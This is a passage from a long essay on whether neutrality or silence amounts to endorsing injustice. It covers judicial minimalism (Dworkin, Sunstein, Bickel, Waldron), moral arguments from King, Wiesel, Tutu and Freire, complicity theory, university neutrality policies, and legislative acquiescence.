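Dworkin's strongest argument concerns judges who have already decided what the Constitution requires. He thought the Supreme Court both protects individuals' constitutional rights and shapes the country's institutions over the long run. A justice who is thinking about the long run may want to move slowly, for example by giving same-sex couples the tax benefits of marriage now and leaving marriage itself for later, so that public opinion can develop and the states can experiment. Dworkin acknowledged these advantages, but he argued that if she believes the Constitution already entitles the couples to marry, her plan lets thousands of people suffer a harm that nobody can undo. The Court had delayed in this way on interracial marriage, turning away two challenges before it ruled in 1967.

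His more recent example was the detention of suspected terrorists. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), Justice O'Connor wrote that detainees have constitutional rights but limited her ruling to American citizens. Four years later, in *Boumediene v. Bush*, the Court held that foreigners held at Guantánamo have constitutional rights too. Dworkin thought the Court would have prevented much unjust suffering and pointless legislation if it had reached this conclusion in 2004.

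The example is weaker than it looks. Yaser Hamdi was a citizen, so his case didn't raise the question about foreigners, and Dworkin himself conceded that judges often have good reasons to limit the issues they decide, such as when the lawyers have argued only the narrow ones. *Rasul v. Bush*, decided on the same day as *Hamdi*, would have been a better example because it involved foreign prisoners at Guantánamo. The Court relied on a statute to let them challenge their detention, and Congress then amended that statute.

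Sunstein replies that a judge who believes in a right may be wrong. In The New Republic he listed decisions in which the Court struck down laws that he thought Dworkin would want to keep, including a minimum wage law and part of the Violence Against Women Act. Citizens also have a right to govern themselves, and a mistaken ruling takes away some of that right.

Suppose a judge weighing the two risks is 70 percent sure that the couples have a right to marry. If wrongly refusing them would do as much harm as wrongly ruling for them, she should rule for them now. Delay makes sense only if wrongly ruling for them would be more than 2.3 times as harmful as wrongly refusing them (0.7 ÷ 0.3), or if she has reason to think that 70 percent is too high. Sunstein intends his list to supply that reason. Dworkin would object that she can't judge the harm without first deciding whether the right exists,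 but that is too strong, because people act on probabilities all the time. She does, however, have to think seriously about the right to arrive at any probability, which minimalists had hoped she could avoid.

This part of Dworkin's argument supports a limited version of the endorsement claim. A judge who is convinced that the couples have the right to marry, and who could rule for them but decides to wait, shares responsibility for what happens to them in the meantime. She may still have a good excuse. Sunstein, for example, would let judges decline to rule on an unjust practice in rare cases where a ruling might provoke a violent backlash. Her delay doesn't mean she approves of the ban on their marriage, and Dworkin's argument doesn't apply to a colleague who honestly doubts that they have the right.

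### Shallow reasons

Dworkin also objected to opinions that offer little theory. Sunstein holds that shallow reasoning is less prone to error, and lawyers often cite *Lochner* as a warning against deciding cases on grand principles. Justice Holmes encouraged that reading when he wrote in dissent that the Constitution "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics", a Victorian defense of laissez-faire. Dworkin thought Holmes was showing off. Justice Peckham's majority opinion in fact contained very little philosophy. Peckham accepted that states may limit liberty for the general welfare, declined to say in general how far, and distinguished an earlier ruling upholding shorter hours for miners. He then assumed with little argument that baking was a healthy enough trade and that bakers' hours didn't affect the public.

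Dworkin believed that Peckham would have found his decision much harder to justify if he had tried to state a principle. He would have had to explain why the Constitution protects a baker's freedom to work long hours when the Court had allowed states to restrict usury, lotteries and Sunday work. Dworkin said much the same about *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court struck down limits on campaign spending. The justices gave a thin reason for this broad ruling, that limits on spending are limits on political speech. He argued that if they had asked why political speech matters, they might have seen that spending limits can serve democracy.

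Sunstein puts both decisions on his own list of judicial errors but draws a different lesson, that judges should be slower to strike down laws. The two lessons are compatible, since the justices may have both overreached and explained themselves badly. But Sunstein's is better supported, because a policy of deference would certainly have saved the bakers' law and the spending limits, while a demand for deeper reasons might not have. Peckham might have written a long and learned defense of liberty of contract and reached the same result. Neither case is an example of restraint, because the Court struck down a law in both, but they show that a judge can do something drastic while offering very little theory.

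Dworkin's complaint about responsibility is more convincing. His most glaring example was *Bush v. Gore* (2000), in which the majority ended the recount of Florida's presidential vote and expressly declined to endorse a general principle. The justices decided who would be president without committing themselves to a principle about counting votes equally that would have bound them in later elections. Dworkin also accused the Court's conservatives of using shallow opinions to overrule precedents by stealth.

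Fleming makes a related point with a more sympathetic judge, who annuls a conviction for private homosexual conduct on the ground that prosecutions are so rare that nobody knows what to expect. Her real reason is that she thinks public opinion is moving the right way and a bolder ruling might disrupt that progress. Her caution may be wise, but nobody can argue with reasons she keeps to herself. Sunstein sees silence about deep questions as respect for citizens who disagree about them. Dworkin thought it arrogant for unelected officials to grant or deny fundamental rights without stating their principle. The person who loses the case has a stronger claim to an explanation than onlookers may have to the court's silence.

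### Which way integrity leans

None of this gives much support to the direction claim. As Sunstein noted in The New Republic, conservatives have asked courts to use abstract principles against affirmative action and restrictions on property. A minimalist court would often disappoint them. Brink makes the narrower claim, in the American Philosophical Association newsletter, that judges who avoid contested moral judgments will tend to defer to majorities and so underenforce the rights that protect individuals against majorities. That favors the existing decision, though not necessarily the social status quo.

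Judging by integrity can also preserve the status quo. According to Sunstein's review in The New Republic, Dworkin believed that equal citizenship requires a decent minimum of housing, food and medical care, but that judges couldn't order the government to provide it because such a right doesn't fit existing American constitutional law. A judge who rejected a homeless family's claim on that ground would be ruling on what the law requires rather than exercising restraint. The family would still be homeless, just as if a minimalist had refused to hear their case. But they would have a reason they could dispute, and they might ask why a long history of not providing housing should count against providing it now.

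## The moral argument against staying neutral about injustice

Under Dworkin's argument, a judge is partly responsible for a couple's wait only if she believes in their right and has the power to enforce it. Other writers similarly accuse clergy, teachers and foreign governments, who can't rule on anyone's rights. They hold that whoever stays neutral between an oppressor and a victim has sided with the oppressor, which is the moral form of the endorsement claim. People who make this claim often quote Martin Luther King Jr., Elie Wiesel, Desmond Tutu or Paulo Freire, but the four had different people in mind and gave different reasons.

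### What King, Wiesel, Tutu and Freire said

In April 1963 a group of clergymen called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely". King (1963) answered them, and white moderates generally, in *Letter from Birmingham Jail*. The moderates he described told him they shared his goal but wanted him to wait, so they weren't neutral about segregation itself. He replied that his campaign had already waited. It had suspended demonstrations when merchants promised to remove racial signs, but the few signs that came down soon went back up. It then postponed its protests twice because of a mayoral election. King thought delay helped segregationists because they had made better use of the time.

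King was also disappointed in the white churches. Some ministers told worshippers to obey desegregation rulings because they were the law, as a deferential judge might, but he longed to hear them say that integration was right. Others said the gospel had no concern with social issues. He thought people in power locally were comforted by the churches' often silent "sanction of things as they are".

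In his *Acceptance speech* for the Nobel Peace Prize, the Holocaust survivor Elie Wiesel (1986) recalled that the world had known about the persecution of the Jews and kept silent. "Neutrality helps the oppressor, never the victim," he said. He added that silence encourages the tormentor, and that victims need above all to know they are not alone.

When Tutu said that under injustice "there is no in-between position", he was criticizing politicians who had joined a government, not bystanders. Suarez (1984) asked him in *The Bishop and South Africa* about a new constitution that gave seats in parliament to Indians and "coloureds" (the apartheid term for people of mixed ancestry) but not to the black majority. Some coloured and Indian politicians had accepted, saying that the door was opening a crack. Tutu said the government was turning them into collaborators. His better-known remark is that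 a mouse whose tail is under an elephant's foot won't appreciate a bystander's neutrality. Hurst (2021) traces it to *Unexpected News*, a 1984 book that attributes it to him.

In *The Politics of Education*, the Brazilian educator Freire (1985) criticized churches that claimed to stand outside politics. He said that "washing one's hands" of a conflict between the powerful and the powerless means siding with the powerful. He considered some clergy naive about whom their neutrality served and others shrewd enough to know. He thought both groups served the elite, so his criticism concerns the effect of their neutrality rather than its aim.

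Tutu's and Freire's arguments relied mainly on unequal power. Tutu noted that South African parliamentary committees would have four white members, two Coloured members and one Indian member. An outsider who takes no side and tells the members to settle everything by a vote lets the white members win whenever they vote together. But this shows only that neutrality favors the stronger party, which may be in the right. For example, someone who stays out of a fight between the police and a gang of kidnappers probably helps the police.

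King and Wiesel also thought that silence signals permission. This depends on how wrongdoers interpret silence, and a sheriff who ignores the clergy isn't encouraged by their silence. Wiesel also objected that neutral people withhold help, which applies to anyone who could have helped, even if the wrongdoer never notices them.

Wiesel's claim that neutrality never helps the victim is too strong. Neutrality helps the victim when most outsiders would otherwise back the stronger side. A white shopkeeper in Birmingham who stayed out of the dispute did less harm than one who joined the segregationist White Citizens' Council.

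### The argument step by step

Suppose several merchants belong to a white pastor's congregation in Birmingham. He privately thinks their racial signs are wrong but never mentions them. The argument against him needs four premises:

- The signs are an injustice.
- He can do something about them at a tolerable cost.
- He has standing, meaning that it is his place to speak about them.
- His neutrality changes the outcome.

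If all four are true, Black customers are worse off than if he had spoken, and they can fairly hold his silence against him.

Without the first premise, the pastor's silence isn't wrong. If the merchants are merely quarrelling about parking spaces, the pastor can stay out of it. The second premise fails if speaking out requires too great a sacrifice. King wrote that Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other American city, and a pastor who expects a bomb has a much better excuse for silence than one who expects only social awkwardness. King did think people should accept some sacrifice, and he praised ministers who had lost their churches because they joined him.

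King's critics said he had no standing to protest in Birmingham because he came from Atlanta. He replied that a local group had invited him and that injustice anywhere threatens justice everywhere. The second reason would give everyone standing to speak about any injustice, but some roles do require silence. A mediator whom both sides trust may have to keep quiet, for as long as she holds that role, about a wrong that her neighbours ought to denounce.

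The fourth premise can fail even if the pastor could have helped. Perhaps a rabbi persuaded the merchants that same week, so nobody suffered from the pastor's silence. The case is harder when change needs many people. Suppose the merchants will remove the signs if 20 of the city's 50 white pastors ask, and only five do. A sixth request would achieve nothing, so each of the 45 silent pastors can truthfully say that his silence made no difference. Yet if 15 of them had also asked, the signs would have come down. King's complaint about the silence of "the good people" fits the group better than any single pastor. To blame one of them, we would have to add that each had a duty to do his share.

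### Complicity and failing to help

Even if all four premises hold, the pastor has allowed a wrong rather than committed one, and many philosophers think that difference matters morally. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people. Most of us think they may drive past one other person who needs help, but may not drive over someone lying in the road, though one person dies either way. Equating neutrality with taking the oppressor's side erases this difference.

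In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), Chiara Lepora of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that has, or could have, a causal effect. They regard someone who cooperates in committing the wrong as a full wrongdoer rather than an accomplice. Someone whose involvement has no causal effect isn't complicit, and Lepora and Goodin think this may be true of some people who deliberately overlook a wrong happening in front of them.

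Their book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), sets out the minimum conditions for complicity. An accomplice's contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental. She must know that she is contributing and that the other person's act is wrong, or be to blame for not knowing. She need not share the wrongdoer's purpose. Someone who signs a cheque, foreseeing that the recipient will buy weapons and kill people with them, is complicit even if he doesn't want anyone to die.

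Silence can meet these conditions. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, describes criminals who commit another crime because they know that nobody will report them. The silent witness has then contributed to that crime. Likewise, the pastor is complicit if the merchants keep their signs partly because his silence reassures them, and he knows or ought to know it. If they never think about him, he has only failed to help, which may still be a serious failing. The charge of complicity against the churches therefore depends on whether King was right that their silence consoled the powerful.

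Lepora and Goodin also propose a formula for an accomplice's blame:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Suppose we score each factor from 0 to 1, and give the signs a badness of 0.9. The pastor is fully responsible for his silence (1), contributes slightly (0.1) and shares none of the merchants' purpose (0), so his total is 0.09. A printer who knowingly makes the signs, but only for the money, might score 0.5 for contribution, which brings his total to 0.45. The numbers are invented and nobody could measure such things precisely, but the example illustrates how two people can both be complicit and deserve very different amounts of blame.

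*Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* rejects the idea that complicity requires a causal contribution. In its example, a board member who knows that his company is doing something seriously wrong and says nothing seems complicit, even if his objection would have changed nothing. The paper proposes that he is complicit because he failed in a duty to influence his colleagues' deliberations. This account can also explain what the 45 silent pastors did wrong, provided each had a duty to speak. But the paper leaves open how far such duties extend. A board member plausibly has one because of his position, but it is much less clear that a stranger who reads about the company in a newspaper does.

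### The Red Cross

Neutrality can also help people. The Red Cross does not take sides in hostilities or join political, racial, religious or ideological controversies, because it wants every party to trust it. Armies and governments control access to prisoners and to civilians behind the front. If a delegate publicly denounces a government's prisons, that government may never let her colleagues in again, so the Red Cross usually complains to the authorities in private.

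Suppose Red Cross visits protect 2,000 of a country's 10,000 prisoners from torture. A public denunciation has a one-in-ten chance of ending torture in all the prisons. If it fails, the government expels the Red Cross delegates. Speaking out would protect 1,000 prisoners on average (0.1 × 10,000), half as many as the visits. If the chance of success were above one in five, speaking out would protect more. The Red Cross can therefore fully share Wiesel's concern for victims and still reject his rule.

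This defense depends on what silence achieves, and for whom. In October 1942 the International Committee of the Red Cross considered a public appeal about wartime atrocities and decided against it, partly to protect its work for prisoners of war. That work was valuable, but it did little for the Jews whom the Germans were deporting and killing. The committee has since acknowledged its failure. Wiesel's charge is much stronger when silence helps one group and harms another.

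Freire would also have objected, because he thought charitable work that leaves social structures alone, which he called "aspirin practices", preserved the status quo. He may be right about some charities, but a prisoner who needs a doctor this week can't wait for social structures to change. Lepora and Goodin's approach seems better here. They accept that an aid worker may be right to supply a warlord if people would otherwise starve, but they want her to admit that she is contributing to a wrong.

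### The Kalven Report

Universities usually defend neutrality by arguing that it protects their members' freedom to disagree. The classic version is the University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967), which a faculty committee wrote under the law professor Harry Kalven Jr. The committee thought a good university should be "upsetting", like Socrates, and create discontent with existing social arrangements, but that individual professors and students should do the criticizing. It argued that a university can't adopt a collective position without censuring the minority who disagree.

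The committee denied that the institution has standing to take a position, but insisted that its members do. A chemistry professor can condemn a war and her colleague can defend it without either contradicting their employer. This distinction answers the moral argument only if members are actually free to speak.

The committee allowed exceptions. A university must defend itself when society threatens free inquiry. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, receives money or awards honors, and in exceptional cases this conduct may conflict so badly with important social values that the university needs to weigh the consequences. The economist George Stigler dissented on this point. He wanted the university to conduct its business honorably but never to use it to promote moral or political values. According to the Chicago Maroon, another member, Gilbert White, thought administrators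 could handle such cases one by one, while Kalven preferred to emphasize the university's neutral role.

Lepora and Goodin's distinction favors White's position over Stigler's. A university may contribute nothing to a company's abuses by staying silent about them, but it does contribute if it rents the company a laboratory for carrying them out. Its policy on statements can't justify renting out the laboratory.

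### Neutrality policies since 2023

According to Reason, only eight colleges had official neutrality policies before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In *The Rising Tide of Institutional Statement Neutrality*, Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for these policies, counted at least 148 by the end of 2024, 144 in the United States and four in Canada, with about 2.6 million students in total. The College Fix, a news site, later found 157 on the group's list, about 6 percent of the more than 2,600 four-year institutions in the United States.

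Growth seems to have slowed since. Soucek (2026), in *The Institutional Neutrality Myth*, cites a Heterodox figure of just over 160. New policies still appear. Middle Tennessee State University adopted one in March 2026, according to ACTA's *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality*, a list kept by an American trustees' and alumni group. In Britain, Times Higher Education's *Fifth of UK universities publicly embrace 'political neutrality'* (2026) reported that a campaign group had found that 18 percent of 178 universities, or about 32, had made a formal commitment.

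Not all of these universities chose neutrality freely. Soucek writes that campus speech groups encouraged some to adopt it, conditions on federal funding put pressure on others, and some state legislatures required it. A university that adopts neutrality because a legislature requires it has not shown the independence from political pressure that Kalven's committee wanted.

The free-expression group PEN America describes incidents under some of the state laws. North Carolina State University stopped a Palestinian-American writer from reading her book to the public on campus, though it later let her do so at a reframed event. Weber State University in Utah told speakers at a conference on censorship not to describe legislation in ways that "take a side", and the organizers cancelled the conference. In both cases officials imposed neutrality on the individuals whose freedom it was supposed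 to protect. A few incidents don't show how often this happens, and they don't count against a policy that restricts only the university's own statements. But the number of universities with a policy doesn't show whether their professors now speak more freely, either.

### Who decides what is unjust

The main difficulty with the moral argument is its first premise, that there is an injustice. People often stay neutral because they disagree about whether there is one, or about who is suffering it. In the abortion dispute, one side sees women losing control of their bodies and the other sees the killing of unborn children. Both sides can tell a university president that neutrality helps the oppressor, so the argument doesn't help her decide which side is right.

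In his speech, Wiesel condemned apartheid and the persecution of dissidents in the Soviet Union and Poland. He also said that he was sensitive to the plight of the Palestinians but deplored their methods, and that he trusted Israel. A listener could agree with everything he said about neutrality and still disagree with him about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

King supported his first premise with two tests. He said a law is unjust if a majority imposes it on a minority but not on itself, or if the minority had no part in making it because officials denied them the vote. Alabama's segregation laws failed both tests. Tutu proposed asking the victims of apartheid, rather than its perpetrators, whether things were improving. These tests work well when one group rules another and shuts it out of government, but they help much less with abortion, where people disagree about who the victims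 are.

But disagreement alone can't excuse neutrality, because segregationists disagreed with King too. Lepora and Goodin's condition about blameworthy ignorance helps show when doubt is an excuse. A pastor in 1963 who wasn't sure that the signs did any harm could have asked the people they kept out. If he preferred not to find out, his doubt doesn't excuse him. Someone who has studied the arguments about abortion for years and still can't decide has a much better excuse, because if she picked a side, she would be as likely to help the wrong one as the right one.

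People who agree about an injustice may also disagree about the remedy. Tutu urged foreign companies and investors to pull their money out of South Africa. The writer Alan Paton also criticized the government, but a South African broadcast printed alongside Tutu's interview quoted him as saying that it would go against his deepest principles to put a man out of work, "especially a black man". An American shareholder who hated apartheid as they did would still have had to decide whether to sell.

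## The argument that declining to rule is not approval

Judges who uphold a statute declare that the constitution permits what the government has done. An American who kept her shares in a company operating in South Africa did not declare apartheid lawful by doing so. The Yale law professor Alexander Bickel built the best-known defense of judicial silence on this difference. He argued that judges can avoid both approving a law and striking it down by not ruling on it.

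### Upholding, striking down and doing neither

Bickel was arguing against a strict view of what judges owe litigants. The law professor Herbert Wechsler held in *Toward Neutral Principles of Constitutional Law* (1959) that courts must decide every constitutional case properly before them. He also wanted them to decide on neutral principles, meaning reasons they would apply in later cases whichever side gained. A judge who accepts both demands has to either strike down a challenged statute or uphold it, and needs a neutral principle in either case.

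Bickel's *Foreword* (1961), better known by its subtitle, "The Passive Virtues", accepted that the Court must rule on principle but rejected a duty to decide. Bickel observed that the number of far-reaching questions before the Court each term depends partly on the accidents of litigation. If the justices had to answer each question as it arrived, chance would determine when some of the country's deepest disputes were settled. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), he wrote that the Court can strike a law down as contrary to principle or "legitimate" it, his term for upholding it as consistent with principle. He added that "it may do neither", by refusing the case or by using doctrines such as standing and ripeness.

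In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court declined to rule on a Connecticut law of 1879 that made it a crime to use contraceptives. A doctor named Lee Buxton and some of his patients had challenged the law, but five justices voted to dismiss the case. Four of the five reasoned that the patients had little to fear because the state almost never prosecuted anyone under the law. Bickel defended the dismissal because he thought legislators should reconsider a disused law before judges ruled on it. Later that year Buxton helped open a birth control clinic in New Haven. The police arrested him and the clinic's organizer, Estelle Griswold, a court fined them $100 each, and in 1965 the Supreme Court struck the law down. If the justices had upheld it in 1961, Buxton would have had to persuade them to overrule themselves four years later.

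Bickel's main aim was to make the Court a forum for principle, according to an essay on SCOTUSblog, and he admired its 1954 decision against school segregation. But he was writing when nobody knew whether that decision would succeed. Southern officials were still resisting it and, according to another SCOTUSblog essay, the justices had said almost nothing more about race since 1955. Bickel's theory gave them a way to wait without declaring any segregation law valid.

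### What a court adds when it says yes

The idea that upholding a law strengthens it came from Bickel's colleague Charles Black. In *The People and the Court* (1960), Black argued that the Supreme Court's most important work had been approving government actions rather than forbidding them. A government with limited powers needs to convince its opponents that it has stayed within those limits, and its own assurances aren't enough. A court can convince them because it sometimes rules against the government. Black's main example was the New Deal. After 1937 the justices upheld Roosevelt's economic laws, and people who had thought the laws unconstitutional largely came to accept them as law.

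Black meant this as praise, but Bickel saw that the same power could help a bad law. The Court may uphold a statute that a legislature passed tentatively or is close to repealing, and so make it look settled. Legislators who had constitutional doubts can then stop worrying, and reformers lose one of their arguments.

This could happen in two ways. A Supreme Court ruling that upholds a law certainly makes the law harder to challenge, because lower courts have to follow the precedent. It is much less certain that the ruling makes the public respect the law more. Carle recounts that federal judges upheld the Sedition Act of 1798 and sentenced President Adams's critics under it. Their approval infuriated Thomas Jefferson, who turned against judicial review and beat Adams in the election of 1800. The act expired under its own terms the day before he took office. This isn't a clean test of Black's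 theory, because those judges belonged to Adams's party and the Supreme Court never ruled on the act, but it suggests that judges' approval can't make the public respect a law more than it respects the judges.

### Jackson's loaded weapon

In 1942 General John DeWitt ordered everyone of Japanese descent to leave much of the American West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in his home town in California, and a court convicted him for it. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson's dissent (1944) contains the classic statement of the danger in judicial approval.

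Jackson thought the Court's ruling harmed liberty more than the order itself did. A military order seldom outlasts the emergency, and a later commander can revoke it. But once judges explain why the Constitution allows such an order, their reasoning can be used to justify the next one. The principle, he wrote, "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need.

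He had watched this happen within eighteen months. In 1943, in *Hirabayashi v. United States*, the Court upheld a curfew for people of Japanese descent. The justices considered only the curfew, and Chief Justice Stone wrote repeatedly that they were deciding nothing else. In 1944 the majority cited that ruling as a reason to uphold the removal of the same people from their homes. This is awkward for minimalists, who hope that a narrow opinion will do little damage if it proves wrong. Stone's opinion was about as narrow as he could make it, and his colleagues still extended it from a curfew to removal.

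Jackson was right that the ruling would outlast the military order. The army announced the end of the mass exclusion the day before the Court ruled, but the ruling stood for more than seventy years, until a chief justice wrote in 2018 that it had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided", according to Famous Trials' *U.S. v Korematsu*. Jackson was less clearly right that the principle would spread. After 1944 the Court never approved another mass removal of citizens by race, and later judges often cited *Korematsu* for its statement that racial restrictions are suspect. Some people think the principle was eventually used again. The Chief Justice disowned *Korematsu* in a case upholding President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, and Justice Sotomayor accused the majority of using the "same dangerous logic", according to ICAAD's *Korematsu v. United States*.

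Jackson's solution differed from Bickel's because he would have decided the merits, reversing Korematsu's conviction and freeing him. But he also said that courts can't sensibly judge whether a military order is necessary, since they have little choice but to take the commander's word for it, and that they shouldn't have tried to stop the army from carrying out its program. His rule would have kept judges from helping with the removals, but it is hard to see how it would have helped a family whom soldiers had already put on a train. Jackson thought the chief restraint on commanders had to come from their contemporaries' political judgment and from history. Barrett (2005), in *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, shares some of that hope and thinks military leaders who absorb the dissent may hold back of their own accord, but the people in the camps had to depend on the leaders of the time.

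### Why refusing and upholding need separate verdicts

If Bickel and Jackson are right, refusing a case favors the status quo less than deferring to the legislature does. Suppose, hypothetically, that the police fine 100 players a year under the poker ban. If the judges strike down the ban now, nobody else pays a fine. If they refuse the case and a later challenge succeeds after five years, 500 more players pay. If they defer to the legislature and their precedent lasts twenty-five years, 2,500 more players pay.

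Whether a refusal does good or harm depends on how the judges would otherwise have ruled. If most of them would have upheld the ban, refusing the case spares 2,000 people a fine. A judge who is sure that the ban is unconstitutional, but also sure that she would be outvoted, should then vote to refuse the case. If most of her colleagues agree with her, a refusal means that 500 people are fined who otherwise would not have been. A critic who treats both refusals as siding with the status quo will therefore misjudge one of them.

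The difference between declining to rule and approving the ban is smaller if the lower court has already upheld it, because judges in the same state may have to follow that ruling. The ban then lacks only the highest court's approval, and the lack of that approval mainly helps players in other states with similar laws.

### Gunther's reply

Gerald Gunther, a constitutional scholar at Stanford, answered Bickel in "The Subtle Vices of the 'Passive Virtues'" (1964). Bickel insisted that the justices act on principle whenever they rule, but he let them weigh prudential concerns, such as how the public would react, when deciding whether to rule. Gunther summed this up as "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books similarly complained the following year that Bickel wanted to have his constitutional law "both ways".

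Gunther argued on legal grounds that the Court has no general license to decline cases. He accepted the justices' discretion over petitions for certiorari, which Congress had granted them. But Congress had also given some people a right to appeal, including those who had challenged a state law under the federal constitution and lost in the state's highest court. The justices had no authority to turn these people away because the moment was awkward, though critics believed they had done so in *Naim v. Naim*, a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage. Judges may avoid a constitutional question by deciding a case on some other ground, but they must still decide the case.

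The ripeness and standing rules raise a further problem, because they are law too. Judges who privately want to put off the poker question might announce that a player who has only received a police warning isn't yet in enough danger to sue. Lower courts would then apply that rule to a newspaper warned about an article. The judges meant to leave the law unchanged, but they would have made it harder for a newspaper that had no part in the poker case to protect its right to publish.

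Bickel answered the charge of inconsistency with the example of Abraham Lincoln, who held that slavery was wrong in principle but for years did not demand its immediate abolition. Lincoln wasn't being unprincipled, because he never said that slavery was acceptable and never gave up the aim of ending it. The example works as a defense of compromise in general, but it is a weaker defense of judges who use ripeness as a pretext, because Lincoln explained in public why he was willing to wait.

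The legal half of Gunther's reply matters less now than it did in 1964. Congress abolished nearly all mandatory appeals in 1988, so the justices may lawfully refuse almost any case for almost any reason. Most other American judges must still decide the cases properly brought to them. And the justices' wider discretion doesn't address Gunther's deeper point that a power to refuse needs some principle to govern its use. Devins would have the justices settle some disputes, avoid others, and use Bickel's delays alongside Sunstein's narrow rulings. That is sensible advice, but the justices would still have to work out which disputes to settle and which to avoid.

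### Who should decide

Bickel's argument applies only to judges who decline to rule. Judges who uphold a law out of deference need a different defense, and many people base one on democracy. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the most careful version of that defense in "The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review" (2006).

Waldron starts from the fact that reasonable people who take rights seriously disagree in good faith about what rights there are, as they do over abortion and assisted suicide. A society still needs one law on each subject, so it needs a procedure for deciding. People can judge a procedure by how good its results are likely to be or by how fairly it treats those who take part. Waldron thinks the first test doesn't clearly favor courts or legislatures, but the second favors legislatures, because citizens elect the members on roughly equal terms, whereas a few judges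 outvote millions of people they don't represent. Judges can't claim to avoid majority voting either, because when nine justices disagree about a right, they decide it by a majority that can be as narrow as five to four.

Waldron aimed this argument at the institution of strong judicial review and didn't intend it as guidance for judges. But it gives a judge who already has the power a reason not to use it, one that doesn't imply she approves of the law. She is like a returning officer who declares the winner of an election. The officer may think the winner is a fool, but nobody thinks she endorses him by reading out the result, and she isn't to blame for his policies.

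We would blame the returning officer if she knew that someone had stuffed the ballot boxes, and Waldron's argument has similar limits. He assumes a society whose democratic institutions and courts are in reasonably good order and where most people are committed to individual and minority rights but disagree about them in good faith. Neither *Korematsu* nor Alabama in 1963 meets those conditions. A general issued the order in *Korematsu*, and many of the people he removed had never been able to vote because federal law barred immigrants from Japan from becoming citizens. A judge who deferred in either case couldn't say she was respecting a fair procedure.

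Dworkin replied that majority rule is fair only if the law already protects everyone's basic rights. Waldron answered that citizens disagree about which rights those are, so somebody still has to decide. Sunstein took a position between them. Devins explains that Sunstein thought judges should leave assisted suicide to the states, because "reasonable people might differ" and he saw no serious defect in how legislators were debating it. Yet Sunstein also wanted judges to assume that a right to such help exists and to make each state give good reasons for limiting it. Waldron would probably think the judges were still doing too much.

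His view and Bickel's also have different implications for judges. Someone who thinks the legislature is entitled to the last word should want judges to say so and uphold the law. Bickel wanted them to decline to rule and keep the power to strike it down later. A refusal to rule leaves officials unsure whether the law will survive, as Bickel intended. Whether legislators use the delay to reconsider the law is an empirical question.

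### The person still subject to the law

Critics of both arguments point to the people whom the law still binds. In The New York Review of Books, Dworkin complained that many constitutional theorists praise the Court's political strategy without considering the citizens it harms. He wrote that for more than a decade after the justices first avoided the question, states went on jailing people for interracial marriages, though most of the justices had come to think the bans unconstitutional. It did not help those couples that the Court had never approved the bans. Similarly, a ruling for Korematsu in 1944 would have cleared his name at once. Instead, according to the Institute for Justice's *Korematsu v. United States (1944)*, his conviction stood until a court threw it out in 1983.

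Bickel can fairly reply that withholding approval helped Griswold and Buxton, who came back to a Court that hadn't ruled against them. But that help came four years later, and a Connecticut woman who needed a clinic in 1961 still had none. A refusal to rule delays relief for people who have a grievance now and may help people who have one later. The first group didn't agree to the delay, so the judges owe them a reason for it.

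Bickel's distinction defeats the claim that judges who decline to rule have approved of the law, because they haven't declared it valid and have left its opponents free to challenge it again. Whether the public takes a refusal to rule as approval is a separate question. The distinction doesn't help judges who uphold a law, and they can rely on Waldron only if the procedure that produced it was fair. It also doesn't answer the claim about responsibility. Judges who believe a couple has a right to marry, and who have the votes to enforce it, still share the blame for the couple's wait if they decline to rule.

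## When silence can be read as agreement

People often take an official's silence as approval, and American judges have argued since the nineteenth century about when they may do the same. Most of that argument concerns Congress. Legislative acquiescence is the inference that Congress accepts a court's reading of a statute if years pass without Congress amending the statute to reverse the decision.

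This is the endorsement claim applied to legislators, though only the half of it that concerns approval rather than shared responsibility.

### Two refusals to draw the inference

By the late 1930s, judges in tax cases were reading Congress's silence as agreement. In *Helvering v. Winmill* (1938), a dispute about deducting brokerage commissions, the Supreme Court treated long-standing Treasury rules as having "received congressional approval" because Congress had left the underlying statutes unchanged or re-enacted them.

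In *Helvering v. Hallock* (1940), the Supreme Court overruled its own earlier readings of an estate tax provision. The law professor William Eskridge points out in *Interpreting Legislative Inaction* (1988) that the case for acquiescence was strong, because Congress had amended related provisions in response to other rulings but had left those readings in place. Justice Frankfurter rejected the argument, writing that to explain why Congress had done nothing, when Congress itself had not explained, was to venture into "speculative unrealities".

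The next major case was *Girouard v. United States* (1946). Girouard, a Canadian Seventh-day Adventist, wanted to become an American citizen and was willing to serve in the army but not to carry a weapon. In three cases between 1929 and 1931, the Supreme Court had read the oath of allegiance as excluding people who refused to bear arms, although the oath doesn't mention arms. In *Girouard*, the Court overruled those cases by five votes to three.

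Chief Justice Stone's dissent makes a strong case for reading silence as agreement. Bills to reverse the three rulings had been before six successive Congresses. Committees held hearings and members made speeches, but no bill got out of committee. Then in 1940 Congress revised the naturalization laws and kept the wording of the oath. Stone thought Congress had adopted the rulings' reading of the oath as fully as if it had written it into the act. He had dissented from two of the three rulings, but he voted to keep the rule because he believed Congress had chosen it.

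Justice Douglas, writing for the majority, thought the silence could equally mean that Congress wanted to leave the question open. He relied instead on a 1942 law that made naturalization easier for people who served in the armed forces, including noncombatants with religious objections to bearing arms. They took the same oath. Stone replied that Congress was rewarding military service and hadn't been considering what the oath meant.

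Six years after writing *Hallock*, Frankfurter joined Stone's dissent. He may have thought the 1940 re-enactment distinguished the two cases, but Eskridge notes that *Hallock* technically involved a re-enacted statute too.

### Baseball, private schools and affirmative action

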